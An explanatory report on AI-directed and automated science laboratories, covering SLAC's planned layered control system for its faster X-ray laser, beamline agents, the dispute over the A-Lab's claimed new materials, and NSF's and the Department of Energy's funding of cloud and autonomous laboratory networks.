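5. Software picks out the images that show a crystal and combines thousands of them into a structure.

The jet can clog or drift out of the beam, and the two lasers can slip out of time with each other. Finding the timing error after ten minutes limits the loss to those ten minutes, but the team may have lost the experiment if it finds the error a week later during analysis.

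A typical experiment gets three to five 12-hour shifts. Four shifts come to 48 hours, so a problem that goes unnoticed for six hours uses up an eighth of the time. A team that wants a second attempt normally needs another proposal and another run, and LCLS (2026) received 140 proposals for the run from March to July 2026.

### From 120 pulses a second to a million

The upgraded laser is designed to fire a million pulses a second, but LCLS now produces only 120. SLAC finished a new superconducting accelerator in 2023. It gave visiting scientists 33,000 pulses a second for most of 2025, according to Zimmer (2026) in *LCLS-II Status and Plans*. Operators also reached 93,000, a world record for this type of laser. They raise the rate in steps because more beam power could damage the machine, according to Sundermier (2025) in *A new world record*.

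SLAC then shut down the superconducting accelerator at the end of 2025 for an upgrade that will double its energy. Meanwhile, LCLS is running on its older copper accelerator. Zimmer expects a restart in early 2027, but LCLS expects the first X-rays from the upgraded machine no earlier than October 2027.

SPIRE will therefore probably work with 120 X-ray pulses a second for at least its first year. The superconducting accelerator took more than two years after its first X-rays to reach 93,000 pulses a second, so it may not reach a million before the three-year project ends.

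Data volume rises with the pulse rate. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) projects up to 40 terabytes per second at a million pulses per second, or 40 megabytes per pulse. The table applies the per-pulse figure to the other rates as a rough guide, since image sizes depend on the detector.

| | Pulses per second | Time between pulses | Data per second |
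|---|---|---|---|
| Copper accelerator, now | 120 | 8.3 milliseconds | 4.8 gigabytes |
| Visiting scientists, 2025 | 33,000 | 30 microseconds | 1.3 terabytes |
| Record, 2025 | 93,000 | 11 microseconds | 3.7 terabytes |
| Goal | 1,000,000 | 1 microsecond | 40 terabytes |

LCLS (2025) expected to deliver about 7,000 hours of beam in fiscal 2025. Collecting 40 terabytes a second for that long would produce about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), which would be too expensive to store in full.

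Some experiments still need the high pulse rate. Sundermier describes one in which researchers blow molecules apart and use the fragments to work out how the atoms were arranged. They study one molecule at a time, so many pulses hit nothing. If such an experiment needs 100 million pulses, it takes 231 hours at 120 pulses a second, 50 minutes at 33,000 and 100 seconds at a million.

A faster laser also makes robots more useful. Suppose each solid sample needs those 100 million pulses, and a person takes ten minutes to change samples. The change takes up a sixth of the time spent on each sample at 33,000 pulses a second, but 86 percent at a million pulses a second.

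### Why the control system needs layers

At the full rate, an AI model that takes one second to process an image misses a million pulses. SLAC could process every image by running a million copies of the model in parallel, but each result would still arrive a second late, and the system would have to hold 40 terabytes of images in the meantime. A simple circuit that produces a result in 10 microseconds needs to hold only ten images, or 400 megabytes.

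A faster supercomputer would not solve this if it were far away. Argonne is about 3,000 kilometers from SLAC, and light in an optical fiber takes roughly 15 milliseconds to travel that far. Even if the computation took no time, 30,000 pulses would pass before a reply arrived.

The department expects SPIRE to handle decisions on timescales from microseconds to hours, but it did not specify what should make each decision. In the protein experiment, a sensible division might look like this:

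- **Microseconds:** a circuit in the detector counts the bright spots in an image and keeps or discards it.
- **Milliseconds:** a small model near the detector notices that the jet has drifted and moves it back.
- **Seconds to minutes:** nearby computers check whether the team has enough good images at the current laser delay, and a statistical model picks the next delay.
- **Minutes to hours:** an AI agent compares the results with the aims of the experiment and decides whether to continue, change the plan or have a robot load another sample.

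The slower layers can set rules for the faster ones. The agent might decide that an image needs at least 20 bright spots, and the circuit then applies that rule a million times a second without further input from the agent. If the agent picks a bad rule and takes a minute to detect the mistake, the circuit applies it to 60 million pulses. Protection against damage therefore has to be in the fast layer, where a circuit can stop the beam by itself.

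SLAC already has some of the connections it needs for the slow layers. Scientists use the American Science Cloud, part of the Genesis Mission, to analyze LCLS data with AI models while experiments are still running (Stanford, 2026). The SYNAPS-I project brings together SLAC's X-ray facilities, those of other laboratories, and supercomputing centers, according to Berkeley Lab.

### Discarding data at the detector

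SLAC says AI will keep only the most valuable results, so that researchers don't leave with a "mountain of raw data". But the software has to select those results before anyone has seen the images, and if it discards an unexpected result, nobody can recover it.

If 5 percent of pulses hit a crystal and the circuit keeps only images with at least 20 spots, the data shrink from 40 terabytes a second to about 2. But the protein might also form a second, unknown kind of crystal that scatters weakly and produces 12 spots. The circuit would discard every image of it, leaving the team with data only on the crystal it already knew about.

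Filters can also distort ordinary results. If the team wants to know how the crystals vary in size, a filter that favors many bright spots will favor large crystals, so the team will overestimate the average size.

Several safeguards are available:

- **Keep a random sample of the rejected images.** Saving one in 1,000 would add about 2 percent to the stored data. If the unknown crystal appears in one pulse per million, the sample would catch it about every 17 minutes, or some 170 times in 48 hours. If it appears only once an hour, the chance of catching it even once is about 5 percent.
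- **Test the filter before using it.** Operators can choose the upgraded laser's pulse rate, so the team could start at 120 pulses a second and keep everything. Ten minutes would produce 72,000 images, or 2.9 terabytes, and the team could look through the ones the filter would have discarded.
- **Hold uncertain images briefly.** A slower model could take a second look at images with 10 to 20 spots, as long as the system has enough memory to store them while they wait.
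- **Look for anomalies separately.** A second program could save images that resemble neither a normal crystal nor an empty jet.
- **Record the rule.** If the log shows which version of the filter ran and how many images it discarded, another group can at least work out what the data might be missing.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI/ML's Bright Future at NSLS-II* describes models that detect problems during experiments after training on hundreds to thousands of examples. These models should work well for damaged samples and broken equipment, which staff have seen before, but they could easily miss a discovery because it has no earlier examples.

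SLAC does not appear to have published which safeguards SPIRE will use. It has a good opportunity to test them while it waits for the upgraded accelerator. At 120 pulses a second, the team can save all the data from at least some experiments, try different filters on it, and count what each one would have lost.

### What automated experiments have shown so far

Most research on AI agents at X-ray facilities has concerned the slower layers. Much of it comes from synchrotrons, where electrons circulating in a ring supply X-rays to many beamlines at once.

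In 2024, before the current agents, researchers at SLAC and Stanford published a targeted-search method for choosing measurements, called Bayesian algorithm execution. The usual rule, like the one in the battery example, is meant to find the highest value of something, but a scientist may want every recipe that makes nanoparticles of a certain size. The scientist writes a short program that would pick out those recipes from a complete set of results, and the software chooses the measurements that reveal most about what the program would pick. On existing data about nanoparticles and magnetic materials, the method needed fewer measurements than standard methods. SLAC has also worked on closed-loop experiments at its own synchrotron, according to a talk abstract posted by the Advanced Photon Source.

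At Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, a language-model agent now runs experiments on the accelerator itself. Physicists there have to find the right signals among more than 230,000, retrieve old data and write analysis code. In one test, the agent swept the gap between the magnets of an X-ray-producing device in both directions, taking five measurements at each of 30 points, and plotted how the height of the electron beam responded. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* reports that the agent cuts the time to prepare an analysis by a factor of about 100.

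The whole experiment speeds up by less than that because the machine still has to make the measurements. But the time saved matters to a physicist trying to fix a fault while visiting scientists wait.

The agent writes out a complete plan before it operates the machine. Software checks the code, limits what it can read and change, and saves a record of each run. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes operator approval beforehand as optional. Approval would suit SPIRE's slow decisions but is impossible for its fast ones.

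Beamlines are convenient for AI agents because people already run them by computer. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes an X-ray beamline where nobody may enter the experimental enclosure while the beam is on, so staff control everything through Python functions that agents can also call. In the tests, one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it, and a third studied an image to decide where to zoom in. *EAA* (2026) takes a similar approach to tuning optics and finding features of interest, which also require an agent to understand images.

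The longest of these tests took place at Brookhaven. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents mapped films of tiny rods over three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. One scientist set the goals in ordinary language. Separate agents operated the beamline, analyzed the data, chose the next position and reported results.

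The language models set up and directed established scientific programs, which did the calculations. These included Bluesky for the instruments and a statistical program for choosing positions. SPIRE needs a similar layered design, but one that runs much faster. The scientist could also change the goal. The statistical program could use the familiar rule of prediction plus uncertainty to find the brightest region. To find that region's edge, it favored uncertain positions where the predicted brightness changed most steeply.

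In the third session, the agents produced a scientific result by mapping two ways in which the rods pack together. The rods lying flat turned gradually through most of 180 degrees around what looked like a defect, while the upright rods showed no consistent relationship to them.

Luthra and colleagues also kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. Between 59 and 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. This suggests that separate agents and a scientist can catch one another's mistakes, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they all missed. A Claude model did most of the labeling, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, so the two could miss the same mistakes. Human annotators and two OpenAI models checked some of the labels to reduce that risk.

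Agents still need something to load the samples. Brookhaven's sample-handling robot did this in a simulated experiment, and the Advanced Light Source now uses a robot arm on a real beamline. Staff used to stay nearby to change each set of samples, but now they can leave hundreds on a tray. O'Gallagher reports for the facility that the arm scans a code on each set, places it in the measurement chamber and returns it afterward. One of the facility's scientists estimates that robots and algorithms make data collection and analysis five to ten times more efficient.

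The arm follows a programmed sequence, and its developers compare it to a robot barista rather than a self-driving car. They are working on a second phase, in which AI would analyze the results as they arrive and direct another robot to make new samples. They can't test it with X-rays because the Advanced Light Source has no beam for the second half of 2026 and expects to resume in January.

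## Berkeley's A-Lab: disputed discoveries from an automated laboratory

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots directed by AI already make new samples by mixing and baking inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley operate the lab together. It is not one of the four testbeds, and most of its early funding came from the department's Basic Energy Sciences program, not ASCR. But it helps show what the new projects have to get right, because chemists disputed its results even though its robots worked well.

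*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Outside chemists concluded that none of them was new. A correction in January 2026 lowered the count to 36 out of 57 and changed "novel" in the title to "inorganic", according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026).

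### From a calculation to a powder

The A-Lab's loop has five steps:

1. The team picks targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials. For this experiment, it chose crystals that calculations showed to be stable, or very nearly so, and that should survive in air.
2. A model that learned from 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five sets of starting powders, mostly by finding similar compounds. A second model suggests a temperature.
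3. Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dry the slurry in a crucible, heat it for four hours and grind up the product.
4. An X-ray instrument scans the product for eight minutes. Software then identifies the substances in it and estimates the amount of each.
5. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software tries again. It may repeat a recipe 300 °C cooler to see what forms along the way, then choose starting powders that avoid dead ends.

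The first route to one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, reached a dead end because it formed two phosphates that had little energy left to release by turning into the target. The software found a route through a different compound, which had almost ten times as much energy left, and the yield rose by about 70 percent. But by the corrected count, 30 of the 36 successes did not need this step, because they came from the recipes that the software had based on published work.

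People still loaded the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns.

### How X-rays can point to the wrong compound

The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance *d* apart at the angle θ where λ = 2*d* sin θ. The instrument therefore records a series of peaks whose positions depend on the crystal's structure. If the powder contains three substances, all their peaks appear in the same pattern.

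Chemists use Rietveld refinement to work out what the powder contains. They assume a list of substances and calculate the pattern these would produce. They then adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each substance to minimize Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)², where *y*ᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, *ŷ*ᵢ is the calculated intensity and *w*ᵢ is a weight. This gives the best fit for the assumed list, but a different list might fit better.

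The usual score for a fit can make a bad fit look good or a good one look bad, according to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), so experts also look at the plotted pattern before accepting a fit. A large peak that the model doesn't explain is obvious on a plot. The A-Lab relied on a neural network to identify the substances and a second program to refine the fit.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the results compound by compound. They focused on 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and judged 18 of the fits to be very poor. These 36 samples are a different group from the 36 in the correction.

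One of the 18 was Ba₂ZrSnO₆. The A-Lab's model left several peaks unexplained, but Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious ones with four known substances. Two were related barium compounds, which made up 44 and 21 percent of the powder, and the other two were leftover starting materials. On this reading, the reaction had not finished and had produced no new material.

The critics reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. Their main objection is that before claiming a new substance, a chemist has to rule out mixtures of known ones that could produce the same pattern. That objection holds even if some of their fits are wrong.

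### Why disorder matters

The most common problem, in 24 of the 36 samples, was disorder among the atoms. The formula Mg₃NiO₄, for example, can describe either an ordered or a disordered crystal with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the ordered crystal, nickel occupies every fourth metal position in a repeating pattern. In the disordered one, the two metals share the positions at random, so each position has a 25 percent chance of holding nickel.

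Standard calculations cannot put a quarter of a nickel atom in one position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. If chemists have made only the disordered version of a material, the database can show the ordered version as a material nobody has made.

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the A-Lab's targets. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggested a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with one-quarter nickel should come to about 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's own file. The ingredients had combined in the right proportions, but the product was a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

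In other cases, X-rays could not show whether a material was ordered or disordered. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly identical patterns. The measurement neither ruled out a new ordered material nor provided evidence for one. Leeman and colleagues favored the known disordered version, a relative of the pigment Naples Yellow.

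### What counts as new

The A-Lab team had tried to exclude known materials. It removed anything in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has about 200,000 entries, and compositions from a handbook and a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 papers. As far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports.

These checks missed some known materials. Leeman and colleagues found that the A-Lab had correctly identified three of its products, but that other chemists had already reported them, including MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in 1993. The structure database is incomplete, particularly for disordered materials, so it can lack compounds that appear in old papers.

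Researchers also don't agree on what separates a new material from a variation on an old one. If a chemist replaces 10 percent of the sodium in table salt with potassium, the composition changes but the structure stays the same. Researchers in some fields might call the result a new material, since small changes in composition can greatly affect a material's properties. Doped silicon, for example, has very different electrical properties from pure silicon. Leeman and colleagues asked only that anyone claiming a new material explain how it differs from the known ones.

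### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, before the full critique came out. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement (Chemistry World, 2024), but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He also provided more data, including evidence that the samples contained the right elements, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

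That evidence does not resolve the main objections. Mg₃NiO₄ has the same composition whether or not its atoms are ordered. A partly reacted mixture can also have the right average composition, because the leftover powders still contain the original elements.

The correction came just over two years after the original paper. Szymanski and colleagues had reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and the main figures changed as follows:

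| | Original, November 2023 | Corrected, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced the target | 37% | 30% |

X-rays alone could not distinguish the four inconclusive targets from other known substances. Another target, previously counted as a success, no longer appeared in the totals.

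The larger change is that the corrected paper describes the targets as new to the A-Lab, meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe software. It acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them. It also counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. Under these definitions, Mg₃NiO₄ can count as a successful synthesis even if it is not a discovery.

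Some disagreement remains. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues had explained several of the A-Lab's patterns using only known substances. Neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that look alike in X-ray diffraction, might settle a few of these cases.

### Which measures would have caught the problem

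The dispute was about how the team and its software interpreted the products and whether anyone had made them before. The robots were not the problem, although some recipes left unreacted powder.

The A-Lab would have scored well on most of the five measures in the department's call. It ran about 21 experiments a day with little human help, on targets spanning 33 elements. Its task success rate was 71 percent, but its own software classified the results as successes or failures. Repeating an experiment would probably have produced the same powder and the same mistaken identification.

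Provenance would have helped most. Outside chemists could check the work because the team had published its X-ray patterns and structure files, though the chemists had to trace the patterns from graphs. But provenance only makes it possible to find errors. The call did not suggest measuring how often a laboratory's conclusions hold up under an independent check, which is closer to the scientific validity that DART is meant to test.

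A wrong identification can also end the experiments too early, because the A-Lab stops looking for a better recipe once its software identifies a powder as mostly the target. The lab may therefore have stopped work on some of the four inconclusive compounds before making them.

### Repairs and checks in 2026

The A-Lab still needs people at night. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

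The original team reported an average "exception rate" of 3.9 percent across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half. If that means 3.9 percent of samples run into trouble at each of the three stations, about one sample in nine would need attention, or two or three a day at a rate of 21 samples a day.

Other automated laboratories also depend on people. Scientific American describes a $1 million system for studying cow microbes that runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed AI software that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the software checks its own work but still needs an expert.

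The A-Lab's recent work includes much more human checking. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), Walters, McDermott and colleagues tested every possible pair of 46 common starting powders, 1,035 reactions in total. They recorded failures as well as successes, including samples that turned into liquid or clay and that the robots could not handle. Such a dataset can be useful even if it contains no new materials, so it avoids the dispute over novelty.

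Software still analyzed the X-ray patterns first, but a person then accepted or rejected each result and redid the analysis where it was wrong. Two experts separately scored the final fit for each scan on a three-point scale, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 1,351 scans required at least 2,702 evaluations. At five minutes each, these would take 225 hours of expert time, compared with 180 hours for the scans themselves.

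The equipment tests were less demanding. Each sample-handling device went through at least 25 trial runs before the work began. Even 25 straight successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent.

The predictions still miss disorder and earlier reports, and better checking does not fix this. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials from three databases. Three were new compounds with the predicted ordered structures. A fourth had a new structure, but its composition had been in the literature since 1974.

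### How much faster these laboratories are

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no measured baseline. If the lab still ran 21 experiments a day, as it did in 2023, this would imply that a person makes about one sample every five days. That seems slow, since a person could also fill one of the A-Lab's furnaces, which hold eight samples each.

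The figure is even larger for the University of Liverpool's mobile robot chemist, which performed experiments at least 200 times as fast as a person, according to Science in Parliament (2025). Working around the clock instead of 40 hours a week accounts for a factor of only 4.2. The remaining factor of about 48 depends on how fast the person is assumed to work.

Both figures are about the pace of work. A laboratory can also save time by choosing better experiments, which researchers measure with the acceleration factor:

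acceleration factor = experiments the baseline needs ÷ experiments the automated method needs

Both methods have to reach the same result. Suppose the battery group wants a mixture with a conductivity of 10. If random choice takes 120 mixtures to find one and the software takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same median in a review of published results. The factors varied widely and tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust. This makes sense, because random choice quickly becomes less effective as the number of possible combinations grows. With ten possible amounts of each ingredient, three ingredients give 1,000 mixtures and six give a million.

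The total speedup depends heavily on the baseline. A person choosing at random would need 11 days to test 120 mixtures at 11 a day. The robot would need 14 hours to test 20 at 35 a day, so it is 19 times as fast. But a chemist who knows electrolytes would not choose at random. If the chemist needs only 30 mixtures, the acceleration factor falls to 1.5 and the robot is about 5 times as fast. If a student also spends two days on repairs and checks, the robot takes 2.6 days and the chemist 2.7.

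Researchers can instead use a published result as the baseline. Scientific American describes an experiment in which an OpenAI agent directed Ginkgo Bioworks' robots through more than 36,000 reactions and made a protein for 40 percent less than a published benchmark. This is good evidence that the system can improve a process, but it does not show how many reactions a skilled person would have needed to do the same.

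Studies also need to define what counts as a result. Xu and colleagues recommend stating whether it is a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The A-Lab's count for its 17 days is 41 materials based on its software's analysis, or 36 after the team's manual check. If only new materials count and Leeman and colleagues are right, the count is zero and there is no speedup to calculate.

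## The National Science Foundation's $400 million network of automated laboratories

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, is paying for a far larger set of automated laboratories. In July 2026 it picked 20 teams to build "programmable cloud laboratories", which scientists can use over the internet. NSF is investing $380 million over four years, and the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding at least $20 million. NSF's laboratories are meant to run experiments for people who lack the equipment, whereas the purpose of the Department of Energy's testbeds is to make robots better at laboratory work.

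### How a programmable cloud laboratory works

Suppose a chemist at a small college wants a polymer that softens at 40 °C but has no robots to make and test the candidates. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) is building a laboratory called COAST for this kind of work. UCSB (2026) describes a process that would go roughly like this:

1. The chemist describes the goal on a website, and a program called Geppetto turns it into an experimental protocol.
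2. COAST's staff help the chemist refine the plan, and the chemist submits it.
3. A second program, PolyCraft, coordinates the robots and instruments that make and test the polymers, overnight if necessary.
4. A third, Pinocchio, analyzes the results, compares them with the chemist's hypothesis and suggests what to try next.
5. The chemist looks at the data and decides whether to continue.

"Programmable" means users can write their own workflows instead of choosing from a menu. The chemist could ask for 20 polymers and a second round of tests on any that soften below 45 °C. COAST also plans to offer self-driving experiments.

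Before running a protocol, the laboratory has to check whether its machines can carry it out and whether doing so is safe. The safety check matters a great deal at Boston University, whose laboratory will handle genetic engineering. Boston University (2026) wants its system to design a test, make sure it meets safety guidelines, and let the user start it by clicking a button. Its team also wants studies to move from one laboratory to another as they progress, which would make misuse harder to spot. A user could order DNA from one laboratory and have another insert it into a bacterium. Each request might look harmless by itself, so the laboratories would need to compare requests to detect the misuse.

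The new part of NSF's program is connecting 20 cloud laboratories, which it calls nodes. Remote experiments predate the program. Boston University opened its cloud laboratory in 2018 and ran 6,000 COVID tests a day there during the pandemic.

COAST has its own small testbed. A team at Rutgers University will try out new software and robot procedures there before UCSB installs them, so that a faulty update doesn't stop other people's experiments.

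### From $100 million to $400 million

The program began much smaller. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the call for proposals issued that July, offered $100 million for an expected four to six awards. Each award could be worth up to $5 million a year for four years, or $20 million in total, so the money would have covered five awards at the maximum amount.

A year later NSF chose 20 teams and nearly quadrupled its contribution. The average award is $19 million, so the extra money paid for more laboratories instead of larger ones. The four testbeds, by contrast, shared a fixed total.

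NSF did not explain the increase when it announced the awards. The Genesis Mission may be part of the reason. President Trump launched it four days after the proposals were due, and NSF now calls the network a core part of its contribution to the mission.

Only organizations with existing instruments could apply. They could ask for some new equipment but not for buildings. The call also set deadlines, which would fall as follows if the awards began in summer 2026:

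- By summer 2027, each node releases an early version to users.
- By early 2028, it has run complete experiments in its own field.
- By summer 2028, it can serve "friendly" users from outside the project.
- In the third and fourth years, it trains new users, including some from colleges with few resources.
- By summer 2030, it has a plan to keep operating without the NSF award.

NSF releases the money one year at a time, so these awards also depend on future budgets. The nodes won't have many outside users until the testbeds are well into their second year, so the testbeds have some time to produce skills that the nodes could use.

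### Penn State's thin-film laboratory

Penn State received $20 million for a node called LATTICE (Layered and Thin-film Technologies with Intelligent Cloud Experimentation), led by the materials scientist Joan Redwing. Thin films are the layers of material that make up computer chips. Some are only one or a few atoms thick, and they have to be uniform across a whole wafer. Scaled up to the thickness of a sheet of paper, a film 0.65 nanometers thick on a five-centimeter wafer would be almost eight kilometers wide.

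Growing such a film requires close control of temperature, gas flow and time. Redwing's team wants to combine AI and automated controls with sensors that monitor the film as it grows. It also wants to let people in different places coordinate work on several instruments. The team's 20 partners are Argonne, 12 universities and colleges, and seven other organizations, including makers of deposition equipment and microscopes.

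According to Oberdick's *NSF funding supports Two-Dimensional Crystal Consortium’s next chapter*, many of LATTICE's instruments already belong to 2DCC, a national user facility that Penn State has run since 2016. Researchers now travel there or have its staff grow materials for them. LATTICE will let them use a large share of the instruments remotely.

Colleges like Kenyon, one of the partners, could benefit because they are unlikely to buy their own film-growing equipment. Kenyon has sent undergraduate projects to 2DCC since 2018, and one faculty member there does about 90 percent of their projects with the facility.

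But remote access may not be free. According to 2DCC's *Accessing the facility*, any researcher can use the facility for a fee, and graduate students, postdocs and early-career faculty can apply for free extended stays. Under the policy in 2DCC (2023), academic and government researchers paid nothing if reviewers selected their proposals. Penn State does not appear to have published what LATTICE will charge. NSF wants each node to support itself eventually, so fees seem likely at some point, and they could exclude some of the colleges the network is supposed to reach.

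### Comparing the two programs

| | Department of Energy testbeds | NSF network |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Develop and test robot abilities | Run experiments for users |
| Teams | 4 | 20 |
| Planned federal money | $30 million over three years | $380 million over four years |
| Average per team per year | $2.5 million | $4.75 million |
| Who could lead | National Laboratories | Universities, nonprofits and companies with existing facilities |
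| Role of outsiders | Required as project partners | Partners, and later users from across the country |

The average NSF team gets 1.9 times as much per year as the average testbed. Astera's $20 million would raise the NSF average to $5 million a year if the teams shared it equally, but Astera will work only with selected teams. In total, NSF plans to spend $95 million a year and the Department of Energy $10 million.

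The purposes overlap more than they appear to in the table. UCSB will devote nearly 60 percent of COAST's faculty and staff effort to AI and robotics, and NSF asked every node to propose reliability tests and failure analyses. SPIRE is supposed to work at a facility full of visiting scientists, and the free microbe facility that Stiffler describes at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) will also serve outside users.

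Comparing the funding directly is misleading because a National Laboratory already has equipment and staff. SLAC doesn't have to buy an X-ray laser for SPIRE, and other programs already pay the people who run it. Suppose a testbed borrows $2 million worth of robots and instruments, along with three engineers who together cost another program $1.2 million a year. Over three years, the project uses $13.1 million in resources, although its award is only $7.5 million. A team starting from scratch would have to find the other $5.6 million.

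The NSF teams have a similar advantage, since only existing facilities could apply. COAST will use the instruments, staff and users of a facility that NSF is supporting with $43.5 million over a decade. So both averages understate the teams' resources, and nobody has published the figures needed for a fair comparison.

A node also has to pay for supplies, maintenance and user support for as long as it operates, while a testbed could be worth its cost without serving any outside users. If a $7.5 million testbed produced a robot skill that saved each of the 20 nodes a year of one engineer's work, at $400,000 per node, the nodes would save $8 million.

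### Carnegie Mellon's agents

Carnegie Mellon University, one of Penn State's partners, also leads a Department of Energy project to make autonomous laboratories work together. The university's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes AI agents that will write the instructions for robots in each laboratory. Herman Herman, who directs the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, leads the project with partners at Argonne and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories.

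Suppose all three institutions need to move a plate from an incubator to a plate reader. At one, the robot arm slides along a rail, while at another the arm is bolted to a bench and the reader's door opens the other way. An engineer would normally program each robot separately. In this project, an agent would use a description of each laboratory to write the program, then test it in a digital twin before using the real equipment. The team will start at Carnegie Mellon's automated laboratory and run tests at the other two institutions.

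This differs from TRACE, in which laboratories first agree on standard interfaces. The agents would adapt to each laboratory as it is, so a site could join before anyone settled on a standard. But someone still has to test the programs the agents write. Ten tasks at three sites could require 30 programs, and a change to one robot could mean retesting all ten programs at that site.

The project is small. The Department of Energy set Phase I Genesis Mission awards like this one at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, at most a tenth of an average testbed's share. The project's aims are close to those of MAESTRO, which also combines agents, digital twins and reusable skills. Arvind Ramanathan leads Argonne's part and co-leads the lab's robot-assistant project, so he can compare the approaches.

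### PNNL's center and ARCADIA

PNNL leads none of the four testbeds but has its own Center for Robotics and Autonomy. According to PNNL (2026), the laboratory is putting more than $5 million a year of internal money into autonomy, about twice an average testbed's annual share. The center's director, Bob Runkle, said that "autonomy will touch every experiment in five years", but added that this could be "a very small touch or a firm grasp", so even minor uses of autonomy would count.

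The center's main product is ARCADIA, a software platform that connects AI agents, robots and data. A scientist can type a request in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into robot movements. The agents can also help form hypotheses, design experiments and analyze results. People check an agent's actions or conclusions at set points before the work continues.

PNNL says that language models can program precise movements in minutes, whereas an engineer once needed months or years to get a whole system working. The comparison is a little unfair because a whole system also needs safety checks, working instruments and a place for samples. Still, faster programming would help a laboratory that changes its experiments often.

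ARCADIA is meant to serve all of PNNL so that each project doesn't build an isolated system. Malachi Schram, who leads its development, wants research groups to learn from one another's work with agents instead of duplicating it. The same argument applies between laboratories, but it is harder to act on there. Argonne has MADSci, Oak Ridge has INTERSECT, and COAST has its three programs from Rutgers. The Department of Energy has also selected OPAL, a multi-laboratory project that is a platform for autonomous biology laboratories.

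### One platform or several

Douglas Densmore, who founded Boston University's cloud laboratory, argues that research cannot scale up if laboratories in California and New York work differently, and that "there needs to be a standardized platform". Developing separate control software is also expensive. If each of the 24 teams in the two programs assigned two engineers to its own software, at $400,000 per engineer per year, the total would be $19.2 million a year, or 18 percent of the programs' combined annual budget. A shared platform would save only part of that, because each team would still have to connect its own machines.

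Some of the science also overlaps. Purdue University's *Purdue secures $19M from NSF to develop AI-driven programmable labs for semiconductors* describes a node that will work on atom-thin materials for electronics, as Penn State's facility already does. Purdue wants its platform to reduce duplicate research. NSF requires nodes in the same field to collaborate, and Purdue and Penn State could grow the same film and check whether they get the same result.

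The programs may also compete for money. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil also described a vision of an "Internet of Science".

NSF official Erwin Gianchandani had made a similar comparison when NSF announced the funding opportunity in 2025, likening the network to NSFNET, a forerunner of the modern internet. The comparison is an argument for common standards, but reproducing a material in another laboratory is harder than sending a file to another computer. Two laboratories can make a polymer from the same ingredients and get different properties, because those also depend on how each laboratory mixed, heated and stored it.

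That is also a reason to have several programs. Polymers, thin films and living cells need different equipment, and a physicist with two days of X-ray time needs different software from an undergraduate ordering a first experiment. It is too early to know whether agreed interfaces or agents that write their own instructions will work better. If the agencies chose one method now and it failed, all 24 teams would have to replace it. PNNL likewise argues that no organization could do all the work alone.

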